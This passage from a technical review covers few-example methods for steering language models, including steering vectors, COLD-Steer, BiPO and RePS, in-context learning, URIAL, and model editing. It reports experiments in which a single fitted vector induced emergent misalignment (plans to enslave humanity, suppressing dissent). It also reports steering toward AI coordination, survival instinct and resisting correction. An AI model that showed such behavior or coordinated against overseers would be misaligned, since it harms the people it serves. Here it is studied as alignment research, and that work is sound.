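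If each vector is the sum of a part shared by all four and a part unique to it, like the signal and noise in CAA's differences, the median cosine implies that the shared part accounts for about 27 percent of each vector's squared length. Each vector would then have a cosine of about 0.52 with the shared direction, and the average of all four would have a cosine of about 0.77. Dunefsky tried averaging them after a reader suggested it. He only skimmed the outputs, but he found that the model still gave misaligned answers, including plans to enslave humanity.

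The part that the four vectors share may not represent misalignment in general, because all four came from requests for a Python web server that ended in an attack. Dunefsky fitted another vector to make the model answer "Killing all humans" when asked for a fun way to pass the time. Its cosines with the four code vectors ranged from 0.08 to 0.115, with a median of 0.095. By the same reasoning, vectors from the two settings have about a tenth of their squared length in common, so most of what the code vectors share may be specific to code.

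Dunefsky revealed the parts specific to the remote-shell vector by varying its strength on the question about ruling the world. At low strength, most answers were harmless. As the strength rose, more answers included things like suppressing dissent, and coherence fell. At the highest strengths, the model returned to the narrow behavior, writing code, discussing hacking and repeatedly mentioning a "flag", probably because participants in hacking exercises often have to capture one.

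A multiplier scales the common and private parts equally, so the change must come from how the later layers respond to them. Dunefsky suggests that the model reconciles the vector with the question, though he calls this hypothesis extremely speculative. At low strength, only the general idea of bad behavior would make sense in an answer about ruling the world, whereas at high strength the vector would overwhelm the question. He tested this pattern with one vector and one question. If the hypothesis is right, fitting a vector to have a strong effect in several unrelated contexts may work better than turning up the strength of a vector fitted in one.

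### Is a vector too small to memorize its example?

One example was surprisingly enough here, since emergent misalignment in fine-tuning depended on a diverse set of examples. In the comments on Dunefsky's post, one of the researchers behind the fine-tuning result suggested that fine-tuning tends to make a model memorize its training examples, and that only diverse examples make a general solution more likely. On this account, a single vector lacks the capacity to memorize, so a vector that fits the example tends to have a general effect.

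Taken literally, this is probably wrong. Subramani and colleagues had already stored whole sentences in a single vector of 768 numbers. *Memory Tokens* (2025) does it on purpose, overfitting one input vector until a frozen model reproduces a given text. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how far this can go. A vector of d numbers with b bits each can specify at most

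L = d × b / log₂(vocabulary size)

tokens. With 2,048 numbers of 16 bits and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, that is about 1,931 tokens, and a vector as wide as Dunefsky's would have a ceiling of about 4,800. Actual capacity was lower but still large. From one trained input vector, Llama 3.1 8B recovered up to 1,568 tokens of a book with at least 99 percent accuracy, and up to 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. In both cases, the vector removed somewhat under 5,000 bits of uncertainty.

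Dunefsky's targets were much smaller. He estimated that the model would write the file-deleting command with a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰, even when explicitly told to write malicious code. Raising that to near certainty takes about 33 bits. The ordinary request would take more, because the command was presumably even less likely there, but only an astronomically small probability would use up a capacity of thousands of bits. The comparison is rough because Kuratov and colleagues used a different model and added their vectors to the input. In GPT-2, at least, a vector in the middle layers stored sentences better than one at the input.

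The return to hacking at high strength also suggests that the vectors did store details of their examples. A weaker version of the explanation could still be true. A vector that memorizes the code may exist, but gradient descent may first reach a general one that makes all harmful code more likely, because the path to it is shorter. Subramani and colleagues found some evidence that fitted vectors use what the model has already learned. Their vectors reproduced sentences from books better than shuffled words, and shuffled words better than gibberish.

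Dunefsky largely agreed with the commenter but proposed another possible cause. His procedure penalized any deviation from a target log-probability for the harmful code, rather than maximizing the code's probability. He set the target at 0.75 times the code's log-probability when the model was told to write something harmful. If the code's probability under that instruction were 10⁻¹⁰, the target would be a probability of 10⁻⁷·⁵, or about 3 in 100 million. The fit therefore stopped long before the model was likely to write the code, which makes memorization less likely.

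Two changes to the experiment would separate these explanations. The first is to keep the target fixed and increase the number of adjustable parameters, from a vector confined to 50 random dimensions to a full vector and then to LoRAs of increasing rank. If capacity is responsible, the harm should become narrower as the number of parameters grows, even when every version gives the example the same probability. The second is to keep the full vector and gradually raise the target, which should make the harm narrower if the modest target is responsible. Dunefsky said he would try to test the effect of the target.

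Steering vectors may also have too little capacity for some behaviors. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* found that LoRAs on a single layer were enough to cause emergent misalignment, but steering vectors derived from them only partly reproduced the effect. Some of the behavior apparently depends on changes that vary with the input, which a constant vector can't provide.

### Imitating one step of fine-tuning

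COLD-Steer allows the shift to vary with the input without changing the weights for good. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *COLD-STEER*, start from what fine-tuning would do to the activations. Let θ be the model's weights, and let G be the sum of the gradients of the loss over N examples. An ordinary training step with step size η changes the weights to θ − (η/N)G. If Z(x; θ) is the activation for a new prompt x, a small step changes it by approximately

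ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) × J(x)G

where J(x) is the table of derivatives that records how each activation responds to each weight. Computing J(x) for every new prompt would be expensive. But J(x)G is only the rate at which the activation changes as the weights move in the direction G, and a finite difference can estimate that rate. The method moves the weights by a tiny amount εG, runs the model, and compares the result with a normal run:

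ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/(εN)) × [Z(x; θ + εG) − Z(x; θ)]

For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ = 3 and its activation is θ². If the gradient from one example is 2 and the step size is 0.1, a real training step would lower the weight to 2.8 and the activation from 9 to 7.84, a change of −1.16. With ε = 0.001, the finite difference uses a weight of 3 + 0.001 × 2 = 3.002, which gives an activation of about 9.012. Dividing the increase of 0.012 by 0.001 gives about 12, and multiplying by −0.1 gives −1.20, close to the real change.

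Sharma and Trivedi set ε to 10⁻⁶ and add the resulting shift at one layer. Each new prompt requires running the model twice. The software also has to store G, which can have billions of entries, far more than a steering vector, even though the user may supply only 50 examples.

A simpler version averages the gradients with respect to the activations, which gives one constant vector. The difference of means in CAA is a special case in which the loss depends only on how far apart the positive and negative activations are, not on the model's output.

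The table shows results for Llama 2 7B Chat with 50 pairs per behavior. The first three columns of numbers give the share of two-choice questions on which the model preferred the intended answer, and the other three give a GPT-5-mini judge's scores out of 10 for free text. "Mean" is the difference of means and "COLD" is the finite-difference method.

| Behavior | Choice: unsteered | Choice: mean | Choice: COLD | Text: unsteered | Text: mean | Text: COLD |
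|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Accepting correction | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 3.82 | 4.08 | 5.06 |
| Hallucination | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 2.98 | 3.02 | 3.32 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 1.98 | 1.90 | 2.62 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 4.88 | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| Survival instinct | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 5.26 | 5.82 | 6.20 |
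| Sycophancy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 1.23 |

COLD-Steer made the model choose the refusing answer almost every time, but the model was hardly more likely to refuse in free text. For the coordination behavior, the share of intended choices more than tripled, while the text score stayed below 1 out of 10. Sharma and Trivedi attribute the low text scores to the examples, which were multiple-choice questions. They also steered only the first generated token in the text test, which made high scores harder to reach. Either way, the choice results overstate how much the model's behavior changed.

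Some of the multiple-choice results may come from a preference for one answer letter. In the base version of Llama 2, several unrelated methods scored exactly 0.52 or 0.48 on coordination and 0.58 or 0.42 on accepting correction. A model that always gives the same letter would get one of the two scores on each test, depending on the letter.

The claim that COLD-Steer needs up to 50 times fewer examples than the best alternative should also be treated with caution. Its accuracy in the base model stayed mostly flat as the number of examples varied, but on at least three of the seven behaviors, accuracy with 50 examples was exactly the same as with no steering, so the flat accuracy there reflects a lack of effect rather than efficient use of examples. Sharma and Trivedi trained the competing vector by gradient descent for two passes over 50 examples in batches of eight, or about 14 updates.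 More training might have narrowed the gap.

A constant vector sometimes worked better than an input-dependent shift. With ten examples, the constant-vector version was best at matching the survey answers of demographic groups. For Black respondents, it reduced the divergence between the model's answers and the real ones from 2.43 to 0.86, while the finite-difference version reduced it only to 2.14.

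### Training a vector on preference pairs

With a few dozen preference pairs, gradient descent can also fit a vector that favors one response over another. Cao and colleagues introduced bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), which adapts DPO by training a vector instead of the weights. Each pair has a question q, a response r_T that shows the behavior and a response r_O that shows its opposite. At every update, the software randomly sets d to 1 or −1 and lowers the loss

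−log σ(dβ × [log(p(r_T | q, dv) / p(r_T | q)) − log(p(r_O | q, dv) / p(r_O | q))])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how quickly the loss levels off. When d is 1, training adds the vector and rewards an increase in the probability of the target response relative to its opposite. When d is −1, training subtracts the vector and rewards the reverse. This fits a single vector to strengthen the behavior when added and weaken it when subtracted.

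Each fraction compares the steered model with the original one, so BiPO rewards improvement over the original. This can be a problem for unusual behaviors. Suppose the original model gives the target response a log-probability 100 units lower than the alternative, and steering halves that gap. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.007 and can barely fall further, although the model is still far more likely to produce the alternative.

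Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, removed the comparison with the original model. Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), scores each response by its average log-probability per token under steering, and gives the target response more weight the less likely it is under the original model. To steer in the negative direction, RePS removes the part of the activation that points along the vector instead of subtracting the vector, and training favors the ordinary response in that state.

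Each vector was trained on 72 pairs for one concept, such as terms related to apple trees, and tested on new instructions. A judge model rated each response from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made it zero. "Likelihood" in the table means the vector was trained only to make the target responses more probable.

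| Model and layer | Mean difference | BiPO | Likelihood | RePS | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.297 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.698 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.178 | 0.173 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.731 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.322 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 1.075 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 1.072 |
| Gemma 3 12B | – | – | 1.219 | 1.230 | 1.486 |
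| Gemma 3 27B | – | – | 1.228 | 1.269 | 1.547 |

Fitting a vector to the output clearly beat averaging here, but the preference pairs added much less than the fitting did. In the two larger models, RePS scored only 0.01 to 0.04 higher than plain likelihood training. BiPO did no better overall than the difference of means. These concepts are often irrelevant to the question, which is when BiPO's comparison with the original model hurts most, so BiPO may do better on attitudes or personality traits. The 72 pairs also don't include the data from three other concepts that Wu and colleagues used to search for training settings for the whole benchmark.

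Prompting outperformed the vectors in every case except one layer of the smallest model. But the vectors worked better than prompting when a user told the model to ignore its instructions. On 20 rules that prohibited certain content, the RePS vector scored 0.870 in Gemma 3 12B, compared with 0.427 for a prompt placed before the user's message.

Turner, Kurzeja and colleagues at Google DeepMind ended a project after finding a similar pattern. In 2025, they reported that BiPO vectors had raised Gemini 1.5's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by more than 10 percentage points, even after one update on a single question. After an upgrade to the model, training on a single question no longer produced a significant gain. Vectors trained on 256 questions still raised accuracy from 75 to 92.6 percent, but putting the same number of questions and answers in the prompt raised it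 to 95 percent.

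## Examples placed in the prompt

A prompt outscored Google DeepMind's steering vectors without requiring gradient descent, a choice of layer or access to the model's activations. But the model must infer what the examples in a prompt have in common as it reads them, and the change in behavior ends when the prompt is removed.

### Examples as evidence

A common explanation treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. Pretraining shows a model many kinds of text, such as interviews, quizzes and price lists, and predicting the next word is easier if the model can tell which kind it is reading. The examples in a prompt are evidence about this. For a pattern c and its alternative c′, Bayes' rule gives

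log odds of c after the examples = log odds of c before them + log [p(examples | c) / p(examples | c′)]

Each short email adds log 2, or 0.69, to the log odds of the "always short" rule. A learner who starts at 20 to 1 against the rule, or log odds of −3.0, needs five short emails to favor it.

On this account, examples select among patterns the model already has and can't supply a missing one. *LittleLearner* (2026) gives some support for this by testing a 5-billion-parameter model trained only on material up to fifth grade. Without examples, the model solved 34 percent of math problems at that level and 6 percent of harder ones. Worked solutions in the prompt changed how it wrote out its answers, but no style of solution overcame its poor performance on the harder problems. The model was weak even on the material it was trained on, so it may also have been poor at using examples.

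Real models are at best approximately Bayesian, since the order of independent examples shouldn't matter but did for Lepori and colleagues.

### Three examples that make an assistant

A base model often responds to a question by repeating it or adding more questions. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) got base models to act as assistants by putting some general instructions and three fixed questions and answers before the user's question. The whole prompt was 1,011 tokens long. The example questions were about renewable energy, how a detective could get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who had stolen money. The answers were written in ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a list where it suited the question, and a short summary. The answer about torture included words of comfort for the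 user and a constructive suggestion.

They called the method URIAL and tested it on 1,000 instructions. OpenAI's models rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The table shows the averages.

| Base model | No examples | URIAL | Official chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

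The style of the examples mattered more than their number. Ordinary question-and-answer examples raised Llama 2 7B's score only to 3.18. With a single URIAL example, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 4.62. Going from three examples to eight barely changed the 7-billion-parameter model's average. Its safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97, but its other five scores fell slightly.

Lin and colleagues explain the success by comparing base models with their chat versions token by token. On average, the chat model's chosen token was the base model's first choice at 77.7 percent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 percent. The tokens that differed most were often stylistic or cautionary, such as "However", "Remember" and "sorry". This suggests that the base model can already write most of a helpful answer and mainly needs a cue to start one. But the comparison makes the models look more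 alike than they are, because the base model predicted each token from the chat model's answer up to that point, and without that text it might have gone off track in the first sentence.

### URIAL against fine-tuning

URIAL did less well in a broader test. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) evaluated it on MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10.

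| Model | URIAL: first answer | URIAL: follow-up | Official: first answer | Official: follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the official version only on first answers, and only for Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, which Lin and colleagues had already tested. With Llama 3 70B and GPT-4, it was at least a point behind on first answers and more than three points behind on follow-ups. These results show that three examples can't replace a company's whole fine-tuning process, which used far more training data.

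Some of URIAL's success also came from how the software picked tokens. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalized repetition. With those settings, a later version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first answers without examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The examples helped more when sampling was more random, because the base model's answers without them got much worse.

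The low follow-up scores are consistent with the model inferring a pattern from the examples. Every URIAL example ended after one answer, so none showed how to handle a second question. When Zhao and colleagues extended the same three examples to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

Adding more single-turn examples improved first answers until there were about 20 or 30, although more than 200 would fit in Llama 3.1 8B's prompt. One well-chosen example helped about as much. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates for a fourth example and found one that raised that model's first-answer score on MT-Bench from 6.95 to 7.61. Choosing the example by that score inflates the gain, but the example also raised the model's win rate on another benchmark from 7.3 to 8.6 percent.

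They also fine-tuned models on the same examples that they put in the prompt, which is a fairer comparison. With Mistral 7B, the two methods did equally well on first answers up to about 50 examples, and beyond that only fine-tuning kept improving. With Llama 3.1 8B, prompting did better on first answers with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to catch up. Fine-tuning was better at follow-ups in both models.

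*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) made a similar comparison on six simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, naming a country's capital or doubling a number. The model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, got almost nothing right without examples. Its average accuracy was about 85 percent with eight examples in the prompt and 89 percent with 16, and another 16 added less than half a percentage point. Fine-tuning on the same 16 examples reached 86 to 88 percent.

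The methods differed more when the prompt's wording changed. When questions and answers replaced "Input" and "Output", in-context learning still reached 89 percent, but a small fine-tuned update fell to 48 percent. This is probably because the examples in a prompt can be reworded along with the question, while the update was fitted to the old format.

### Newer models and stubborn defaults

Performance levels off early in newer models too, at least on some tasks. In *Exp-Force* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 estimated how hard a robot should grip an object, using records of similar objects in the prompt. Their errors stopped shrinking at around 5 to 10 records. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried up to 20 excerpts for imitating an author's style and got the best results with five. Similarly, going from two samples to ten changed little with the Enron emails. An early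 plateau can mean that the model has learned everything it can from the examples, or that it has stopped using them.

Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions may make the second problem worse. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) distinguish using examples to draw out an ability from using them to override the model's defaults, as when a user wants emails in their own style. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks that require overriding defaults, such as predicting one person's survey answers from that person's earlier ones. The tuned versions were significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, also with examples in the prompt, the tuned versions were better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2.

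The results for one survey of people's values show how the tuned models went wrong. The tuned Gemma made wrong predictions about as often as the base model, but with much more confidence. Given up to 21 of a person's answers, it predicted the next answer correctly 40.4 percent of the time, compared with 42.1 percent for the base model. Its average loss, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the true answer, was 4.10, compared with 1.50 for the base model.

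Sorensen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that instruction tuning creates strong priors that a few examples can't overcome. An experiment by Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, gives indirect support. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favor one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism, then told them to favor the other side. The models complied less often the longer they had been trained.

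A stronger prior seems to be only part of the explanation. Dierking and colleagues also asked the models which of two answers expressed the opposing value, and the models chose wrongly on most of the questions where the instruction had failed. They had become worse at recognizing the behavior as well as less inclined toward it. The experiment used instructions, but if the same happens with examples, adding more examples would help less than if a strong prior were the only obstacle. Training the models only to recognize the two sides restored much of what they had lost and left their defaults mostly in place.

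### Do current models weigh evidence correctly?

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, tested this on a problem with a known best answer. The prompt lists n numbers scattered around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 60, and the model has to predict the next number. A description may add that the mean itself came from a distribution centered on 510 with a standard deviation of 10. That is as precise as c = 60²/10² = 36 examples, so the best prediction is

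(c × 510 + n × average of the numbers) / (c + n)

If four numbers average 540, this gives 513. A model that just averaged the numbers would answer 540.

They then measured how many extra examples would reduce a model's error as much as the description did. For the ideal predictor, the number was 34.6. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B matched this when they could reason in writing before answering, but no model reached a third of it when answering directly. The models could use the information, but they didn't weigh it properly without working through the problem. Good results with reasoning are therefore weak evidence that in-context learning itself is Bayesian, since the models may just be doing the arithmetic in their written reasoning.

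The ideal value dropped from 34.6 examples to 5.0 when the description had a stated 10 percent chance of being wrong. Nearly all of the remaining value came from checking the description against the numbers, since a predictor that never updated the 10 percent chance got only 0.3. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 again matched the ideal with reasoning, but got only about 1 without it. These results are a good reason to include a few examples with any instruction that may be out of date.

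### One equation for examples and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that examples and steering vectors both work by changing the log odds of a behavior:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

N is the number of examples, and m is the multiplier that sets the strength of the steering vector, called λ in the description of CAA. The other four values are constants fitted to a given model and behavior.

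The constant b is the log odds with no examples and no steering. It is strongly negative for behaviors the model rarely shows on its own.

The term γN^(1−α) is the evidence from the examples. If every example shows the behavior and each counts equally, the evidence is proportional to N, as with the emails. But language models usually gain less from each additional example. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the nth example contributes A/n^α, where A is a constant and α is between 0 and 1. Adding up the first N contributions gives approximately

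A × N^(1−α) / (1−α)

and γ stands for A/(1−α). With α = 0 there is no discount. With α = 0.5, it takes four examples to provide twice as much evidence as one. The learner who needed five short emails would then need 19, if the first email still counted for 0.69.

The steering term assumes that the log odds are linear in the activations **v** at some layer, equal to **w**·**v** plus a fixed offset for some direction **w**. Adding m times a steering vector **d** to the activations then changes the log odds by m(**w**·**d**). The constant a is **w**·**d**, so a given m shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains.

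The probability of the behavior is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)). This makes an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α), because a given amount of evidence matters most when the model is undecided. Raising the log odds from −4 to −3 increases the probability from 2 to 5 percent, while raising them from 0 to 1 increases it from 50 to 73 percent. The crossover N*, where the behavior becomes more likely than not, is the point where the log odds equal zero:

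N* = [−(b + a·m)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

If b + a·m is already positive, the model needs no examples.

Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the log odds are −4 + √N, so the crossover comes at 16 examples. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, √N has to reach 2, which takes 4 examples. If it subtracts 2, √N has to reach 6, which takes 36. The table gives the probability of the behavior in each case.

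| Examples | No steering | Steering adds 2 | Steering subtracts 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 50% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 50% | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 36 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 50% |
| 64 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 88.1% |

The same steering vector therefore reduces the number of examples needed by 12 when applied in one direction and increases it by 20 when applied in the other. With 16 examples in the prompt, it moves the probability from 50 percent to 88 or 12 percent, depending on the direction, but with no examples it has much less effect. Someone who tested the vector only on an empty prompt could easily conclude that it hardly works.

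### How well the equation predicts behavior

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five personas that models rarely adopt by themselves: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The dataset for each persona has 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. The persona's answer is "yes" to half and "no" to the rest, so a model can't match it by always giving the same answer. The researchers put up to 128 earlier questions with the persona's answers in the prompt, and used CAA to compute the steering vectors.

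They ran Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with 25 different numbers of examples and a range of steering strengths. For each combination, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random selections of examples. They then fitted the four constants separately for each model and persona, each time leaving out a few neighboring steering strengths and predicting the results for them.

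The predictions for Llama correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98 on average, and the predicted crossovers correlated with the real ones at 0.97. Qwen and Gemma gave similar results, though Qwen's crossover correlation was lower, at 0.91. The equation also worked for Llama 3.1 70B, which began to match the personas after only a few examples.

These correlations are impressive for an equation with four constants, but the test was fairly easy. The held-out data used steering strengths between or near those in the fit, and the fit already included every number of examples tested. A high correlation is also easier to get when many values are close to 100 percent, as they were with long prompts. Predicting the crossover from prompts with at most eight examples would be a harder and more useful test.

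The results support the claim that the effects of examples and steering add up in log odds. They are weaker evidence for the Bayesian interpretation, in which steering changes the prior and examples supply the evidence. The equation only adds the two terms, so it would fit just as well if steering also supplied evidence. An ordinary logistic regression on N^(1−α) and m has the same form and makes no reference to beliefs.

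The equation holds only within a certain range of steering strengths, which was narrower for the two nihilistic personas than for the other three. Outside that range, the effect of steering stopped being linear, and at the highest strengths the answers approached 50-50 even with many examples in the prompt. Steering had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini, so there was nothing for the steering term to predict. The equation was also fitted to averages, which can hide large differences between individual prompts.

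Almost all the tests used yes-or-no answers, and the equation allows only two possibilities, the persona and everything else. But the three emails fit at least 28 rules, and evidence for one rule is usually evidence for several others. Tests with fixed answer choices can also overstate a change in behavior, as they did with COLD-Steer.

### Getting more out of each example

The diminishing value of later examples may depend partly on how a model processes its prompt. A transformer stores vectors for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, trained models with up to 1.2 billion parameters to pause after every 256 tokens, process those tokens again and revise the stored vectors. They call these pauses "sleep".

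On code written after the models' training data was collected, a model that processed each stretch twice predicted the text as well as an ordinary model with 2.1 times as much context. Processing each stretch four times raised that figure to 2.39. The models with sleep also learned more from examples. In one test, the prompt labeled movie reviews "foo" or "bar" instead of negative or positive, so the model had to learn from the examples what the labels meant. The ordinary model gained less and less as examples were added, while the models with sleep kept improving.

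The advantage appeared only after the first pause. Within the first 256 tokens, the models with sleep predicted text slightly worse than the ordinary one, so a prompt with three short emails might not benefit. Training and reading the prompt also took about two or four times as much computation. Lee and colleagues trained all the models on the same amount of text, but they didn't give the ordinary model the same amount of computation, for example by making it larger.

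## Editing the weights from a single example

Model editing changes the weights, so its effect lasts without a prompt or a steering vector. Most methods work from one example. They compute a small weight change in one or a few layers that makes the model give the new output, and add a constraint meant to protect the model's other outputs. Researchers developed these methods to correct facts and only later tried them on behavior.

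### A fact as a key and a value

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To find which layer to edit, they ran GPT-2 XL three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal. The second added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle". The third kept the noise but restored a single activation from the normal run. Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points.

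Most of this effect came from the layer's MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. ROME treats the MLP's second weight matrix, W, as a lookup table. The input to W is a key vector **k** that identifies the subject, and the output W**k** is a value vector that holds what the model associates with that subject.

To insert a fact, ROME first computes a key **k**\* by averaging the subject's keys after 50 random snippets of text. It then finds a value **v**\* by gradient descent, much as Dunefsky fitted a steering vector to one piece of code. The value has to make the new answer likely while barely changing how the model continues a phrase like "The Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

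Ŵ = W + (**v**\* − W**k**\*)(C⁻¹**k**\*)ᵀ / (**k**\*ᵀC⁻¹**k**\*)

where C describes how keys from a sample of Wikipedia text are spread over the possible directions. Applying Ŵ to any other key **k** gives

Ŵ**k** = W**k** + s(**k**) × (**v**\* − W**k**\*), with s(**k**) = **k**\*ᵀC⁻¹**k** / **k**\*ᵀC⁻¹**k**\*

Like a steering vector, the edit always pushes the output in the same direction, but its strength s(**k**) depends on the input. If C is ignored and **k**\* is (1, 0), a key of (0.6, 0.8) gets 60 percent of the push and a key of (0, 1) gets none. Including C makes the strength less sensitive to directions that are common in ordinary text. The strength depends on the subject's key, whatever the question about the subject is.

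### Learning to edit

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) trains small networks to edit a model's weights. Ordinary fine-tuning on one example tends to overfit, so the model may miss rephrasings of the question or change unrelated answers. The paper's method, MEND, takes the gradient from a fine-tuning step on the example and passes it through an editor network, which turns it into a better weight change. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, the gradient has 100 million entries, but for a single token it is the product of two vectors with 10,000 entries each, so the editor only has to process 20,000 numbers.

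To train the editor, the software repeatedly applies an edit, such as making "Boris Johnson" the answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", and computes

loss = −0.1 × log p(new answer | rephrased question) + change in predictions on an unrelated input

MEND trains an editor to turn one example into a weight update that changes the model's answer to a rephrased question, such as "Who is the UK PM?", but not to an unrelated one, such as "What team does Messi play for?" The training loss updates only the editor. Afterward, a user can edit the model in a single step with one example, but the editor has already learned from many others. The dataset for GPT-style models contained about 68,000 edits, so MEND resembles what Perez and his co-authors call "multi-distribution" few-shot learning.

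Meng and colleagues compared these methods on CounterFact, a set of false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them. The first two columns of numbers show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last column shows how often it still gave the correct answer the higher probability for similar subjects, such as other physicists.

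| Method | Original statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0% | 97.0% | 5.5% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME changed the model's answers to paraphrases of the edited prompt without also changing many of its answers about similar subjects. Training MEND on CounterFact made it change more of the answers about similar subjects, probably because its loss penalizes changes only on randomly chosen inputs, which are rarely similar to the edited one.

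ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction, so after an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", the model may still complete "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" as it did before. MEMIT, the successor introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads each edit over several layers and can make about 100 times as many edits at once as other methods. But *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied edits one after another to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and found that performance on neighboring facts declined steadily with both ROME and MEMIT.

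### One example under a strict cap

CounterFact's paraphrases are still short statements about a subject that ROME has been given. Hewitt and colleagues set a harder problem, in which the method receives only text and the test sentences are more complex than the example.

In their pronoun task, the example is "The nurse said", followed by "he" or "she". The loss is

|log p(he) − log p(she)|

which is zero when the two are equally likely. The test uses sentences such as "I went over to talk to the nurse;" and the model passes if neither pronoun is more than 1.5 times as likely as the other. The hard negatives are texts that have already given the nurse a pronoun, for instance by mentioning "her steady hands". There the model should keep using the same one. A model that had learned to make "he" and "she" equally likely everywhere would pass the main test and fail this one.

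The cap on the rise in average loss leaves little room for side effects, so an edit has to be very narrow to have much effect. If the original loss is 3 per token, the strictest cap, one part in 100,000, allows an increase of 0.00003. An edit that affected one token in 1,000 could lower the probability of each of those tokens by only about 3 percent. If it affected one in 10,000, it could lower their probabilities by about 26 percent.

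"One example" here means one example per behavior. Each dataset has between 20 and 1,000 behaviors, and the model trains on all of them together, so they share the cap. The method also uses ordinary text to keep the model close to the original, and a separate validation set to choose the training settings.

Hewitt and colleagues first tested Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, setting the cap at one part in 10,000. LoRA did best on average, ahead of MEMIT and full fine-tuning. But on the pronoun task, it made the models noticeably worse at repeating a pronoun that had already appeared in the text. No method meaningfully reduced stereotyped completions, such as "coldhearted" in a sentence about researchers.

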